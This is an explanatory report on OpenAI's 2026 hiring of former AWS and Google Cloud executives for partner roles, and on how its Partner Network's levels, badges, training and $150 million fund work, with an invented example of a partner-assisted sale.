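# OpenAI's hiring of AWS and Google Cloud executives for its Partner Network

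## What selling through partners means, and what was reported in November 2026

During 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired several executives from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, two of the largest companies that rent out computing over the internet. Most had worked there with partners, the outside firms that sell, install or build on a technology company's products. They now do similar work at OpenAI. The company announced its first program for such firms, the OpenAI Partner Network, on 14 June and opened it on 15 July.

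The November date comes from one article, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026), published on 6 November by CRN, a trade publication that covers the partner business. It profiles five of the hires. Philip Larson, Brian Kane and Dali Rajic had worked for Google, and Ignacio Guillen and Jason Adae had worked for AWS. The article covers moves "over the past several months", and none of the five happened in November. Larson and Adae joined in July, OpenAI named Rajic in August, Kane's move became public in September and Guillen's in October.

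Most of the detail comes from the executives themselves. Larson, Kane and Guillen each announced the move on LinkedIn, and CRN could not reach any of them for comment when it first reported the news. Adae gave CRN an interview, published as *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity* (Haranas, 2026). There is little reason to doubt the job titles, since a false one would soon be discovered. Claims about achievements at a former employer are harder to check. In September, for example, *OpenAI Hires Another Google Cloud Global Partner Executive* (Haranas, 2026) cited Kane's LinkedIn profile for the statement that he had set up a center for joint selling at AWS. The November roundup repeats the statement without citing the profile.

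OpenAI appears to have announced only one of the five hires itself. On 13 August, OpenAI (2026) named Rajic chief revenue officer, in charge of its whole revenue organization. CRN lists Rajic among its "partner executive hires", but the job covers much more than partners, and the announcement doesn't mention outside firms that sell OpenAI's products.

The only outside comment in the roundup is from Justin Copie, chief executive of Innovative Solutions, who welcomed the hires. CRN had already quoted his remarks on 22 October, in Haranas's *OpenAI Hires Former AWS Partner Sales Leader To Drive AI Channel Growth* (2026). Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner and plans to move customers' OpenAI work onto AWS, so Copie has an interest in the hires succeeding.

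The list of five leaves out Colleen Kapase, who heads OpenAI's partner business. She left Google Cloud in March, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Taps Former Google Cloud Lead for Partnerships Role* (2026). It also leaves out Scott Rosecrans, an AWS sales leader who appears in Haranas's *The 10 Biggest AI Channel Moves Of 2026*, a CRN list of 30 November. OpenAI was recruiting sales staff elsewhere at the same time. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reported a series of hires from SpaceX's AI companies.

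### Direct selling and the channel

A company that sells directly employs its own salespeople, who find customers, agree on prices and sign contracts. The company keeps the whole price and knows its customers firsthand, but it needs staff in every country and industry where it wants to sell. It must also either help customers with installation or leave them to handle it themselves.

A company that sells through partners relies on outside firms for some of the work of selling its software and getting it working. The industry calls these firms collectively the channel. A partner program is a vendor's published rules for admitting, ranking, training and paying them. Often the vendor's own staff sell the software and the partner gets it working.

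Businesses normally buy technology through the channel. The research firm Omdia estimates that 65% of the world's IT spending will go through it in 2026, down from 69% in 2025, and expects 63% in 2027, according to its sister company Channel Dive. Omdia analyst Alastair Edwards attributed the decline to a very small number of data-center owners who buy servers and processors directly in enormous quantities. He thinks partners' influence is still growing.

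Much of the work of adopting AI comes after the purchase. When it launched the Partner Network, OpenAI (2026) argued that the abilities of the models no longer limit what companies get out of AI. It said the hard part is choosing the right uses, connecting the model to existing systems and getting employees to work differently. This diagnosis favors OpenAI, which makes models, but Channel Insider's *Why OpenAI and Anthropic Are Betting on Channel Partners* (2026) points to the same demand, describing integration, security and continuing support as the everyday business of partner firms.

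### Kinds of partner

Consultancies advise clients on which tasks are worth giving to an AI model and how the department using it should change, and they charge for their time or by the project. In CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*, Kapase named McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as examples, and added that OpenAI also wants specialist AI companies of 100 to 150 people.

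Systems integrators connect new software to what the customer already uses, such as its databases and login system. They too mostly charge by the project. Some are very large, such as Accenture, which had revenue of $69.7 billion in its 2025 financial year.

Once the system works, a managed service provider runs it for the customer, deals with faults and charges a recurring fee, usually monthly.

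Resellers buy licenses from the vendor at a discount, resell them under their own contract and keep the difference. CDW, a large American reseller, reported a gross margin of 22.8% for the last quarter of 2025, so it had about $23 left from every $100 in sales after paying for the goods. That margin is an average over everything CDW sells and doesn't show what a reseller earns on ChatGPT.

An independent software vendor (ISV) builds its own product using OpenAI's models. Customers pay the vendor, and the vendor pays OpenAI according to how much the product uses the models. A hospital that buys such a product may never deal with OpenAI. OpenAI has advertised for a *Program Lead, ISV & Marketplace Partnerships* to run a program for these companies.

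Firms often fit more than one of these descriptions. An Omdia analyst told Channel Dive that half of Accenture's revenue now comes from managed services. Samsung SDS became the first Korean company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, in December 2025, and had more than ten business customers for it by March 2026. It also offers consulting, technical support and security services for the product. What a partner may do depends on its contract. SK AX, another Korean integrator, signed with OpenAI in May 2026 as a "service partner", while Samsung SDS and LG CNS hold the right to sell, according to Asia Business Daily's *SI Big 3 Join Forces with OpenAI... More Options for Enterprise ChatGPT*.

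A firm's incentives also depend on how it earns money. A reseller earns more from every extra license, while an integrator that charges by the day earns more from a long project. A customer who waits two years for a working system may buy fewer licenses in the meantime, so the vendor has to reward resellers and integrators for different things.

### What a partner executive does

Deciding on those rewards is a large part of a partner executive's job. OpenAI's job postings give the most concrete description of the work, though the actual job may differ from the one advertised.

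The work begins with recruiting partner firms. On its partner page, OpenAI asks applicants to describe their capabilities, technical expertise and experience with customers. Someone then has to decide which firms to admit and get their staff through training. Kapase told CRN that she had no target for the number of partners and would rather have fewer good ones.

OpenAI's *Partner Programs* (2026), a job posting from May, sought someone to design the program's levels, the conditions for moving up, the discounts and the renewal terms. OpenAI later created a separate job for the payments, *Partner Incentive Design & Execution Lead*. The person in that job decides which firms may claim funding and what event triggers a payment, checks the claims and settles disputes. The choice of event matters because a vendor that pays once the customer is using the system is more likely to get working systems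 than one that pays when the contract is signed.

Much of the rest is co-selling, in which two companies work on the same sale and share what they know about the customer. According to OpenAI's job listing *North America Co-Sell Leader*, the team compares OpenAI's list of customers and prospects with a partner's, a practice known as account mapping, and looks for companies where one side has a contact that the other lacks. It then makes a plan for each promising company and reviews progress with the partner's executives. The leader is responsible for meeting a revenue target for sales that involve a partner. OpenAI offers $450,000 to $490,000 plus equity for this job, compared with $239,000 to $265,000 plus equity for the job of designing the program.

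Selling through partners can cause disputes over who owns a customer. Two partners may pursue the same company, or a partner may find a customer and then watch the vendor's own salespeople close the deal without it. Vendors write rules to limit these disputes. Under deal registration, a partner that reports a prospective sale early gets a better discount or some protection from rivals. Incumbency protection favors the partner that already serves the customer. The security company 7AI included both in the program it launched in 2026, according to Haranas's year-end list. OpenAI's *Partner Director, SI Partnerships* mentions "partner attribution", the record of which partner contributed to which sale. That director works with integrators that specialize in AWS.

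Ordinary sales is a different job from managing partners, even when a partner is involved. OpenAI's *AWS Specialist Seller, Strategic Pursuits* works on particular large customers that OpenAI and AWS are pursuing together. The seller judges whether a deal is realistic, makes the business case, negotiates and closes. A seller has succeeded once the customer signs, but a partner executive needs other companies' salespeople and engineers, who do not report to OpenAI, to bring in and complete business month after month.

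A corporate alliance is different. Before any partner can sell OpenAI's models on AWS, senior executives and lawyers have to negotiate an agreement between the two companies to offer them there. A separate OpenAI team, Product Partnerships, manages these relationships. OpenAI's *Partner Manager, Cloud Service Provider Partnerships* role covers launch dates, product plans, billing and security, and most of the work is done with engineers. The partner executive then takes over. OpenAI's *Partner Director, GTM Cloud Partnerships* role (GTM stands for "go to market") involves turning a signed agreement into something that salespeople on both sides use, with joint business plans, regular reviews and a way to deal with complaints. The two jobs probably overlap a good deal, because problems such as billing errors affect both.

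### One sale from first contact to working system

In the following example of a sale, the companies and figures are invented, and each role goes to a separate firm so that the payments are easy to follow.

An insurance company wants to settle claims faster. It pays a consultancy $200,000 to study its claims department, and the consultancy recommends using a model to read incoming claims and draft the first reply. OpenAI has earned nothing so far and may not know the insurer is interested.

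The consultancy and OpenAI's partner manager compare account lists, a step called account mapping, and notice that an OpenAI salesperson has been trying for months to get a meeting at the same insurer. They agree to co-sell. The consultancy brings in the head of claims, and OpenAI sends an engineer to demonstrate the model. The insurer doesn't pay for this stage. OpenAI's salesperson hopes to earn a commission on the eventual contract, and would have a strong reason to keep partners out if selling through them brought a smaller commission. The partner manager is responsible for preventing that.

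The insurer buys all its software through a reseller and wants to go on doing so. A year's licenses have a list price of $1,000,000. The reseller pays OpenAI $900,000, charges the insurer the full price and keeps $100,000. Now a second reseller complains that it showed ChatGPT to the insurer's IT department in the spring and that the sale belongs to it. The partner manager looks up which of the two registered the deal first and finds for the reseller that the insurer chose. (The insurer could instead have used OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. AWS has opened Bedrock to resale by its own partners, and in that case part of the money would have passed through AWS.)

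A systems integrator then spends five months connecting the model to the claims database, setting which employees can see which files, testing the drafts against old claims and training the staff. It charges $1.5 million, of which the insurer pays $1.4 million and OpenAI pays $100,000 to get the project moving. OpenAI's contribution in this example is based on Kapase's statement in CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* that the $150 million OpenAI has set aside for partners will offset some of their delivery costs, as well as pay for training and marketing. Once the system is running, a managed service provider takes it over for $25,000 a month.

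The insurer has spent $2.9 million, counting one year of licenses and one year of operation. OpenAI has received $900,000 and handed back $100,000. The four partners have taken in $2.1 million, most of it for the integrator. In the second year the licenses renew, and OpenAI gets another $900,000, the reseller $100,000 and the managed service provider $300,000. The consultancy and the integrator get nothing unless they can sell the insurer a new project.

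## The five executives and their jobs at OpenAI

Philip Larson is the only one of the five executives who runs the OpenAI Partner Network. Jason Adae, Brian Kane and Ignacio Guillen manage relationships with partners, and Dali Rajic is in charge of all of OpenAI's revenue. CRN's November roundup nonetheless describes all five as "now leading" the network and the company's partner expansion worldwide. Describing them all as hires from AWS and Google Cloud is also somewhat imprecise, because Rajic came from a security company that Google had recently bought, and Guillen had left AWS six months before the news of his job at OpenAI.

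| Executive and month of the news | Job before OpenAI | First reported title at OpenAI | Title in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Larson, July | Managing director, Google Cloud Partner Network | Senior director, OpenAI Partner Network | Same |
| Jason Adae, August | Head of partner sales for the UK and Ireland, AWS | Director of AWS partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Director of partnerships for the same region |
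| Dali Rajic, August | President and chief operating officer, Wiz | Chief revenue officer | Same |
| Brian Kane, September | Head of global partner development management, Google Cloud | Member of the Go To Market Staff | Director, cloud partnerships |
| Ignacio Guillen, October | A short spell at the consultancy Eliza, after leading partner sales for commercial accounts at AWS | Go-to-market partner director | Same |

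### Careers and duties

Larson had run partner programs for most of the previous 16 years. From 2010 to 2018 he worked on the program at VMware, which makes software that lets one machine do the work of many and had more than 80,000 partners at the time. He then spent 18 months at Google Cloud and nearly five years at the data company Snowflake before returning to Google Cloud to manage its partner program. CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google Cloud Partner Director To ‘Shape And Scale’ Global Ecosystem* covered his move on 13 July, the day he announced it on LinkedIn. He says he is responsible for the strategy, design, launch and worldwide operation of OpenAI's program, including its levels, payments to partners and training. Outside confirmation of at least his title comes from the consulting firm Eliza (2026), which quoted him under it in a press release on 16 July.

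Larson probably didn't design the program from scratch. OpenAI had published the program's levels, budget and training target a month before his LinkedIn post, and the program opened two days after it. He may have started work some time before he announced the job, but much of the design must already have existed. It is still fair to describe him as "hired from Google Cloud to lead the Partner Network", although Colleen Kapase, a vice president, ranks above him.

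Adae spent eight years at AWS, where he ran partner sales in the UK and Ireland and led sales through technology partners across Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). He had also managed partners at Microsoft. When Haranas interviewed him in early August, his title covered only partnerships with AWS, and his job was to expand joint sales with AWS to large organizations. In Haranas's November article, he is director of partnerships for all of EMEA, and AWS is one of the companies he deals with. OpenAI may have given him this much wider job, or CRN may have shortened his title, but neither article explains the difference. Either way, Adae works with partners in one region and doesn't lead the network.

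CRN's description fits Rajic least of all. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) recounts his career in software sales. In 2012 he joined AppDynamics, which makes tools for monitoring how well software runs, and rose to chief revenue officer. He helped pitch the company to investors for a stock market listing, but Cisco agreed to buy it for $3.7 billion in January 2017, just before its shares were due to start trading. Rajic stayed two more years, as the deal required, then moved to the security company Zscaler and in 2024 to Wiz. He came to work for Google only because it bought Wiz, for $32 billion in 2026, so he was there for well under a year.

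Rajic started at OpenAI in the last full week of August and runs a commercial organization of roughly 1,200 people. Former colleagues told Forlini that he treats selling mainly as a science. He follows a checklist called MEDDPICC, which requires salespeople to find out, among other things, who controls the customer's budget, how the customer will decide and who at the customer's company will argue for the purchase. The answers help managers judge whether a deal is realistic and forecast revenue. Rajic also judges new salespeople within a few months by early signs such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations they have arranged. One former colleague said those who fall short have to leave quickly.

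Rajic has some experience with partners. The head of one Google Cloud partner credited him with helping to start Wiz's partner program, according to CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google’s Wiz President As New CRO To ‘Scale’ AI Models*. But this person spoke anonymously and was still considering joining the program, so the remark is weak evidence of how well Rajic ran it.

Kane has worked for Microsoft, AWS and Google, the three largest cloud providers. He was a presales manager for Microsoft's cloud business from 2007 to 2010. Between then and his move to Google Cloud in 2022, he ran AWS's relations with independent software vendors for more than two years and held business development jobs at two makers of virtual and augmented reality headsets. According to Haranas, Kane oversaw technology partners at Google that brought in billions of dollars in business, and he led a group of partners building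 products on Gemini, Google's AI model.

Kane's first title at OpenAI, "Member of the Go To Market Staff", didn't indicate his rank or duties. By 22 October Haranas was calling him director of cloud partnerships, and Kane has since written on LinkedIn that he leads the team that sells jointly with Google Cloud. He may well have had this job from the start. He is responsible for this one large alliance, while Larson is in charge of the Partner Network. Kane's job is to deal with his former employer, as Adae's is to deal with AWS. Kapase said in November that OpenAI was only starting to sell with Google Cloud, while its business with AWS and Oracle was already growing (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*).

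Guillen joined AWS in 2018, after working in sales at Cisco Meraki and Google Cloud. Over eight years he managed sales through partners to startups, small businesses and large companies, and finally to what AWS calls commercial accounts. CRN wrote that he is now "in charge of go-to-market" at OpenAI, meaning everything involved in getting a product to customers. That is almost certainly too broad, since Rajic runs sales and Kapase runs partnerships. Guillen's job is probably narrower, like a partner director's job that OpenAI has advertised, which covers only one group of partners. He wrote only that he was looking forward to working with customers and partners.

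He also didn't come straight from AWS. He left in April and then worked briefly at Eliza, which CRN described as a startup that advises on AI and installs it. A consulting firm called Eliza was among the first partners OpenAI named in June, according to Channel Dive, alongside much larger firms such as Accenture and McKinsey. OpenAI's partner directory lists it at the Advanced level, the middle of three. None of these sources connects Guillen with the OpenAI partner, but it is probably the same Eliza, since both are AI consultancies that dealt with OpenAI's people in the same few months. Guillen also wrote in October that he had spent the past few months helping customers apply AI, which is consistent with working at an AI consultancy.

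If it is the same firm, OpenAI hired Guillen from one of its own partners that works with no other developer's leading models. He would have arrived with some idea of how OpenAI treats a small partner. Hiring a partner's staff can sour the relationship, but there was no sign of that when Haranas (2026), in *Going ‘All In’ On OpenAI*, interviewed Eliza's chief executive, Stephen Garden, in November. Garden said OpenAI had rewarded his firm's loyalty. He also had good reason to stay on friendly terms, since Eliza had won around 50 OpenAI customers during the year and was pursuing another 100 with OpenAI.

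### Kapase and Rosecrans

Kapase has a better claim than any of the five to lead OpenAI's partner business. She is OpenAI's vice president of strategic global partnerships and ecosystems. She previously spent three years at Google Cloud, where she was vice president of channels and partner programs, and before that led partner teams at Snowflake, VMware and Citrix. According to Channel Insider, she announced her move on 21 April, and Google gave her old job to David Smith, who had led channel sales at Microsoft. She may have joined OpenAI too early to be included in CRN's list.

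Kapase and Larson both worked at VMware, Snowflake and Google Cloud, and both helped create the partner program that Google Cloud opened in January 2026. They also overlapped at Snowflake. *Colleen Kapase*, an author page on Snowflake's website, lists articles she wrote there in June 2022 and June 2023, when Larson was running the company's partner program. He followed her from Google Cloud to OpenAI within about three months. It seems likely that she was involved in hiring him, although CRN's reports don't mention it.

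Scott Rosecrans moved from AWS to OpenAI in about January 2026. He had joined AWS in 2016, stayed more than five years, left briefly for the payments company Stripe, and returned in 2022 as vice president of AI sales and strategic pursuits. CRN's *OpenAI Hires AWS AI Sales Leader* gave his new title as vice president, strategic pursuits. Rosecrans said he would work on large customers and expansion abroad. This is a sales job, so he is part of the wider move from AWS to OpenAI without being a partner executive.

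### Who reports to whom

OpenAI has described only the top of this organization. Rajic leads the global revenue organization. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over that organization in early July, and a source told Forlini that Brockman decided to hire Rajic. Rajic therefore probably reports to Brockman.

The reporting lines below Rajic are less certain. CRN's *Channel Superstar Colleen Kapase Joins OpenAI To Lead ‘Epic’ Go-To-Market Model* reports that Denise Dresser, Rajic's predecessor, announced Kapase's appointment in April, and that Kapase wrote of joining her. This suggests that partnerships came under the chief revenue officer then, and they presumably still do. The titles of Larson, Adae, Kane and Guillen suggest that they work somewhere below Kapase, but none of them named a manager when announcing the move. Adae, Kane and Guillen, who deal directly with partners,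 seem more likely to work alongside Larson than to report to him, because his stated duties concern the rules and payments that apply to all partners, while they have partners of their own to look after. Rosecrans is a salesman, so he is probably in a separate branch of Rajic's organization.

### Turnover above the partner team

Most of the management above these people changed in 2026. OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment as chief revenue officer on 9 December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Appoints Former Slack CEO as Chief Revenue Officer*. Eight months later it announced that Rajic would replace her. Brad Lightcap, formerly chief operating officer, said the same week that he was leaving for a new project. Fidji Simo, chief executive of applications and second only to Sam Altman, had stepped down in July for health reasons but remains an adviser. Kaylin Voss, who led sales in the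 Americas, was also leaving after five months.

Accounts differ on why Dresser left. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) quotes a LinkedIn post in which she said that leaving was her own decision and a difficult one. OpenAI thanked her and said she would pursue other opportunities. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an anonymous source who described that summer's departures as an overdue removal of managers who had underperformed.

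Poor sales in the weeks before she left can't fully explain her departure. Brockman told staff that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen more than 20% in July alone, and 32% among business customers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI hires Dali Rajic as CRO*. But OpenAI was still trying to catch up with its rival Anthropic in sales to businesses, and Brockman was choosing his own managers for that effort.

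Kapase, Rosecrans, Larson and Adae all joined before Rajic and now work in an organization he runs. This could matter a good deal to the partner staff. Rajic's early tests of a salesperson, such as the number of first meetings, show fairly soon whether someone is finding customers. A partner director may spend the same months getting an integrator's engineers trained, with no sale until much later. Whether Rajic applies the same tests to partner staff is not public. Kapase was still in her job three months after his appointment, when Haranas (2026) interviewed her about the program in *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*.

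Current and former employees told Forlini that the constant changes were exhausting. OpenAI replied that its leadership turnover was similar to that of other fast-growing companies. One of Forlini's sources wondered whether Rajic would still be at OpenAI in 12 or 18 months.

### Pay, shares and other reasons to move

None of these executives has said publicly that money was the reason for joining OpenAI, as one would expect in a LinkedIn post or an interview about a new job. Rosecrans compared AI now with cloud computing in 2016, when he joined AWS, and saw the same room for growth. Adae gave Haranas several reasons, including his colleagues, OpenAI's spending on partners and the number of people who already use ChatGPT. Kane wrote warmly of Google and called leaving it a difficult decision. Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the partner firm BizCloud Experts, told Haranas that OpenAI has "a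 very large wallet", but he was talking about the market for staff in general, and nothing suggests he knew what Kane earns.

OpenAI hasn't published the pay of any of the people discussed here. The best public guide is its advertisement for a partner director to work with integrators that specialize in AWS, which offers $266,000 to $380,000 a year plus shares. Applicants need at least eight years' experience in partnerships or similar work, and should know how AWS sells with partners, including its marketplace and its system for exchanging sales leads with them. Adae and Guillen both seem to qualify. The range is a reasonable guess for a job like Guillen's in the United States, but a poor guide to what a vice president or chief revenue officer earns.

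A salary in that range may not be much of a raise for a senior employee of Google or Amazon. Both companies also pay such people partly in shares, which they can sell on the stock market. OpenAI's shares don't trade there yet, and a listing could make them worth much more. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz wrote in June 2026 that joining OpenAI or Anthropic before it went public offered even well-paid staff of big technology companies "a rare payday". They were writing about Google's AI researchers, who can probably ask for far larger share grants than a partner director can, but the advertisement shows that partner directors get shares too.

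How much those shares gain depends heavily on when a person joined. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion when Rosecrans moved, $852 billion after a funding round in March and $1.25 trillion in its latest round. A hypothetical grant of shares worth $400,000 to a new employee at the March valuation would now be worth about $587,000, or somewhat less after allowing for the shares OpenAI has since issued to new investors. OpenAI had originally hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the latest round, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. At that valuation, the grant would have been worth about $657,000.

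The executives' payday from a stock market listing is also further away. In August CRN wrote that OpenAI was considering a listing later in the year, while Forlini thought 2027 likely. By early December Altman was no longer aiming for 2026, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter. Kane and Guillen, who joined in the autumn, may have received shares at a price close to the current valuation. If so, they have gained little so far and depend more than the earlier hires on OpenAI's sales picking up again.

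## How the OpenAI Partner Network works

The Partner Network, which Philip Larson runs, ranks partner firms in three levels, Select, Advanced and Elite. OpenAI unveiled it at its first partner summit, in San Francisco on the weekend of 13 and 14 June, and opened an online portal for partners, Channel Dive reported. The first members were mostly very large firms such as Accenture, PwC and Boston Consulting Group. When the program opened more widely a month later, Kapase wrote on LinkedIn that firms asking how to become a partner now had "a clear path" (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*).

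In February 2026, before it announced the Partner Network, OpenAI formed the Frontier Alliances with the consultancies Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey. It also had a small program for service firms, which joined by invitation or application, and the program had no published levels, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *The AI Partner Programs MSPs Have Been Waiting For*. That article, published on 6 July, was evidently written without knowledge of the Partner Network, which OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier, so it is a better guide to the older arrangements than to what OpenAI was offering by the summer.

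OpenAI's program page lists three steps for joining. A firm applies, and if OpenAI accepts it, its staff get training and technical help. The firm can then sell and install OpenAI's products alongside OpenAI's own people. An application is only a request "to be considered", and OpenAI doesn't state on the page why it might refuse a firm.

### What moves a firm up

In its June announcement, OpenAI named four criteria that apply at every level: sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI and experience deploying systems. It promised "a high bar" for each. It published no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much a partner must sell, how many trained employees it needs or how many projects it must finish to become Advanced or Elite. OpenAI's public pages also don't specify when it reviews a firm's level or what would cause a firm to lose it.

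Kapase gave more detail in an interview for CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*. A firm that wants to move up must first earn a specialization, a mark of proven skill in one area. OpenAI then looks at how many sales the firm is pursuing with it and how many customer projects the firm has delivered. Kapase called deployment the most important of these and OpenAI's biggest need. She expected to add data on customer satisfaction "over time", so it was not among the requirements when the program started.

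Kapase put the word "selling" in quotation marks herself and explained that she meant working out with a customer which changes would be worth making, so a consultancy that never resells a license could presumably get credit for it. The counts she described are easier to collect than a judgment of quality, but they leave out a lot. A project that gives 20 lawyers a search tool and one that rebuilds a bank's call center might each count as one deployment, unless OpenAI weights them by size. A partner could also finish many projects that its customers later abandon. Customer satisfaction data would help catch this if OpenAI collected it some months after the partner had left.

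Large firms have an advantage in any program that counts sales and projects. Kapase also wants small specialist companies, but it is unclear whether they can reach Elite because OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds or said whether it adjusts them for smaller firms.

By November, Kapase was telling Haranas that the requirements were probably the highest she had ever seen for such levels, but that partners were "just blowing through them". Both could be true if many firms had already done a lot of OpenAI work before they joined, as some clearly had. Eliza, the consulting firm, announced its Advanced status on 16 July, one day after the program opened, and reported that it had already got more than 20,000 of its customers' employees using ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, so OpenAI must have counted work from before the program existed. Alternatively, the requirements may be less demanding than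 Kapase suggests, and outsiders can't rule that out without the numbers.

### Specializations and badges

OpenAI's announcement named three areas for specialization: Codex, cybersecurity and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Kapase added a fourth, the application programming interface (API), which customers' programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The specializations require quite different skills. A firm with the Codex specialization should be able to help a software department change how it writes and checks code, while one that specializes in the API should be able to build a product from scratch.

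Specializations are meant to help customers narrow their search for a partner. An insurer that wants an agent to handle claims, for example, has little use for a partner that has only trained programmers on Codex, even if that partner ranks higher overall. OpenAI also wants specializations to keep partners up to date with its products. It hasn't published the requirements for earning a specialization, such as how many employees must pass an exam or whether a customer must vouch for the firm's work.

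A partner's employees earn badges individually. By November, OpenAI offered about 15 kinds, some for sales staff and others for technical staff, on subjects such as building agents, cybersecurity and ChatGPT. Haranas likened them to specializations, but Eliza's Stephen Garden called them OpenAI's equivalent of certifications. Garden's description fits better, because Eliza had collected roughly 500 badges, which would be impossible if each firm could earn each kind only once. OpenAI also introduced 18 "competencies" in November. Their names suggest another mark of skill, but how they relate to the specializations is unclear.

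Keeping any of these marks current is difficult. Kapase told CRN that major new models were coming out every six weeks, and that a partner could no longer get certified in January and rely on it to sell for the rest of the year. At that pace, OpenAI would release about four major models between the program's opening in July and the end of December. Kapase wants partners to train continuously and to assign experts who work only on OpenAI's products. But OpenAI's public pages give no expiry date for badges, so a customer would need to ask when the holder earned one.

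### The Forward Deployed Experts pilot

The most demanding training is for partners' engineers who install complicated systems at large organizations. OpenAI's own staff for this work, called forward-deployed engineers, join a customer's team until the product is in use. Under the Forward Deployed Experts pilot, these engineers teach their methods to people from partner firms.

Kapase described the training as the highest level OpenAI offers to individuals. OpenAI's own engineers lead it at the company's headquarters. Participants learn the technology and how OpenAI's engineers get a customer to rethink the way its employees work. To pass, they must work through realistic cases and show they can produce results for a customer. Kapase wants the graduates to operate "as an extension of our team", which would let OpenAI take on more large projects than its own engineers could handle.

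Accounts differ on who may join the pilot. OpenAI announced it for "a set of founding partners", without mentioning a level. Kapase said the training would be part of the requirement for reaching Elite, but CRN's 17 June summary of the program described the pilot as available only to partners that were already Elite. Firms can't be required to take the training to become Elite if only Elite partners can get it, so CRN probably simplified what Kapase had said. OpenAI also gave this kind of training to Eliza, which had joined at the middle level, Advanced. Garden said in November that Eliza's engineers had just attended a "forward-deployed engineering boot camp" with OpenAI, though the boot camp may have been separate from the pilot.

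### What the $150 million pays for

Kapase said in June that OpenAI's $150 million covers training, part of partners' delivery costs, and market development funds, which a vendor gives its partners for joint marketing such as events and advertisements.

In November she described the spending in more detail. Before a sale, OpenAI helps pay for proofs of concept, small trials that show a customer whether an idea works with its own data. It also pays for hackathons, where a customer's or partner's staff spend a day or two building something with the models. After the sale, it helps pay for deploying the product or developing an agent. The money reduces the customer's risk at two points where a deal often stalls. A trial may never lead to a purchase, and a company that has bought 1,000 licenses may find a year later that only 100 people use them and cancel the rest.

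The $150 million works out to $500 for each of the 300,000 consultants OpenAI aims to certify, though this figure gives only a sense of scale. Training is one of several uses of the money, so it must receive less than $500 per consultant, but OpenAI hasn't published the split. An online course costs very little for each additional student, while a week at headquarters with OpenAI's engineers could easily cost many times $500. Partners also bear a large cost outside the $150 million, because their consultants can't bill customers for the days they spend studying.

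In the invented example of the insurance company, OpenAI contributed $100,000 to a $1.5 million project. The whole fund would pay for 1,500 such contributions, with nothing left for training or marketing. Divided evenly among the roughly 2,500 partners that Kapase reported in November, the fund comes to $60,000 each. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't divide it evenly, and a small firm that wins one or two subsidized projects might gain far more than its size would suggest. For a firm the size of Accenture, $60,000 would make little difference, and joint sales and early access to OpenAI's products are worth more.

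Kapase confirmed to Haranas that more money would follow in 2027, without giving an amount.

### "Quality versus quantity"

In its June announcement, OpenAI promised to "train and enable 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026". Kapase set no target for the number of partner firms, which she called "a quality versus quantity game". She wanted firms that focused on AI and could keep up with OpenAI.

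The two goals can coexist, since a few very large firms could supply most of the 300,000 certified people. Across 2,500 partners, the target averages 120 certified people per firm, which is more than many small partners employ. Accenture and its peers therefore have to do most of the training, and even an excellent small specialist firm adds very little to the total.

There is still some tension between the certification target and high standards. The target rewards OpenAI's partner team for getting as many people as possible through the courses by December, while harder courses would produce better consultants but fewer of them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has lowered its standards to reach the number, and Haranas described the training for badges as rigorous. But OpenAI hasn't published pass rates or exam content, which would be the simplest way to show that its standards are as high as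 Kapase says.

OpenAI also seems to have changed what it counts. In November, Haranas reported the goal as 300,000 badges, dated it to the start of 2026 instead of June, and quoted Kapase as expecting to pass it that month. Badges are a much easier target than consultants because one person can earn several. If each person earned all 15 kinds, 20,000 people could reach the goal. Kapase didn't say how many people the badges represent, but the number is probably between 20,000 and 300,000. She may have meant badges from the beginning and spoken loosely in June, but OpenAI's written promise was about consultants, and 300,000 badges would fulfill it only if hardly anyone had more than one.

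### What Select status tells a customer

Several small firms announced in August 2026 that they had become Select partners. LOW/CODE Agency (2026), a Miami company of just over 40 people that builds software for other businesses, did so on 4 August. Transformworks (2026) and zeb (2026) followed on 13 August, and Techlusion (2026), a studio near Seattle with a little over 30 engineers, on 21 August.

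Large parts of the four press releases are the same. Each firm says it will "continue working with OpenAI" to help organizations use AI "responsibly and effectively", and that it will help customers get more useful work from every token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge for their models. Eliza had used the same sentences in July for its Advanced status. OpenAI almost certainly supplied the text and left gaps for the firms to fill. Companies often do this for their partners, and it doesn't reflect badly on the firms, but readers can't learn anything about an individual firm from most of the wording.

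The details the firms added themselves are more informative, though they come from companies advertising their services. Techlusion has built on OpenAI's models since its founding in 2022 and reports more than 50 applications in use. LOW/CODE Agency reports over 400 projects since 2019 and names Coca-Cola and American Express among its clients, but some of those projects must predate ChatGPT, and the firm doesn't say how many used OpenAI's models. None of the four firms mentions a specialization, how many of its employees are certified, or what work persuaded OpenAI to accept it.

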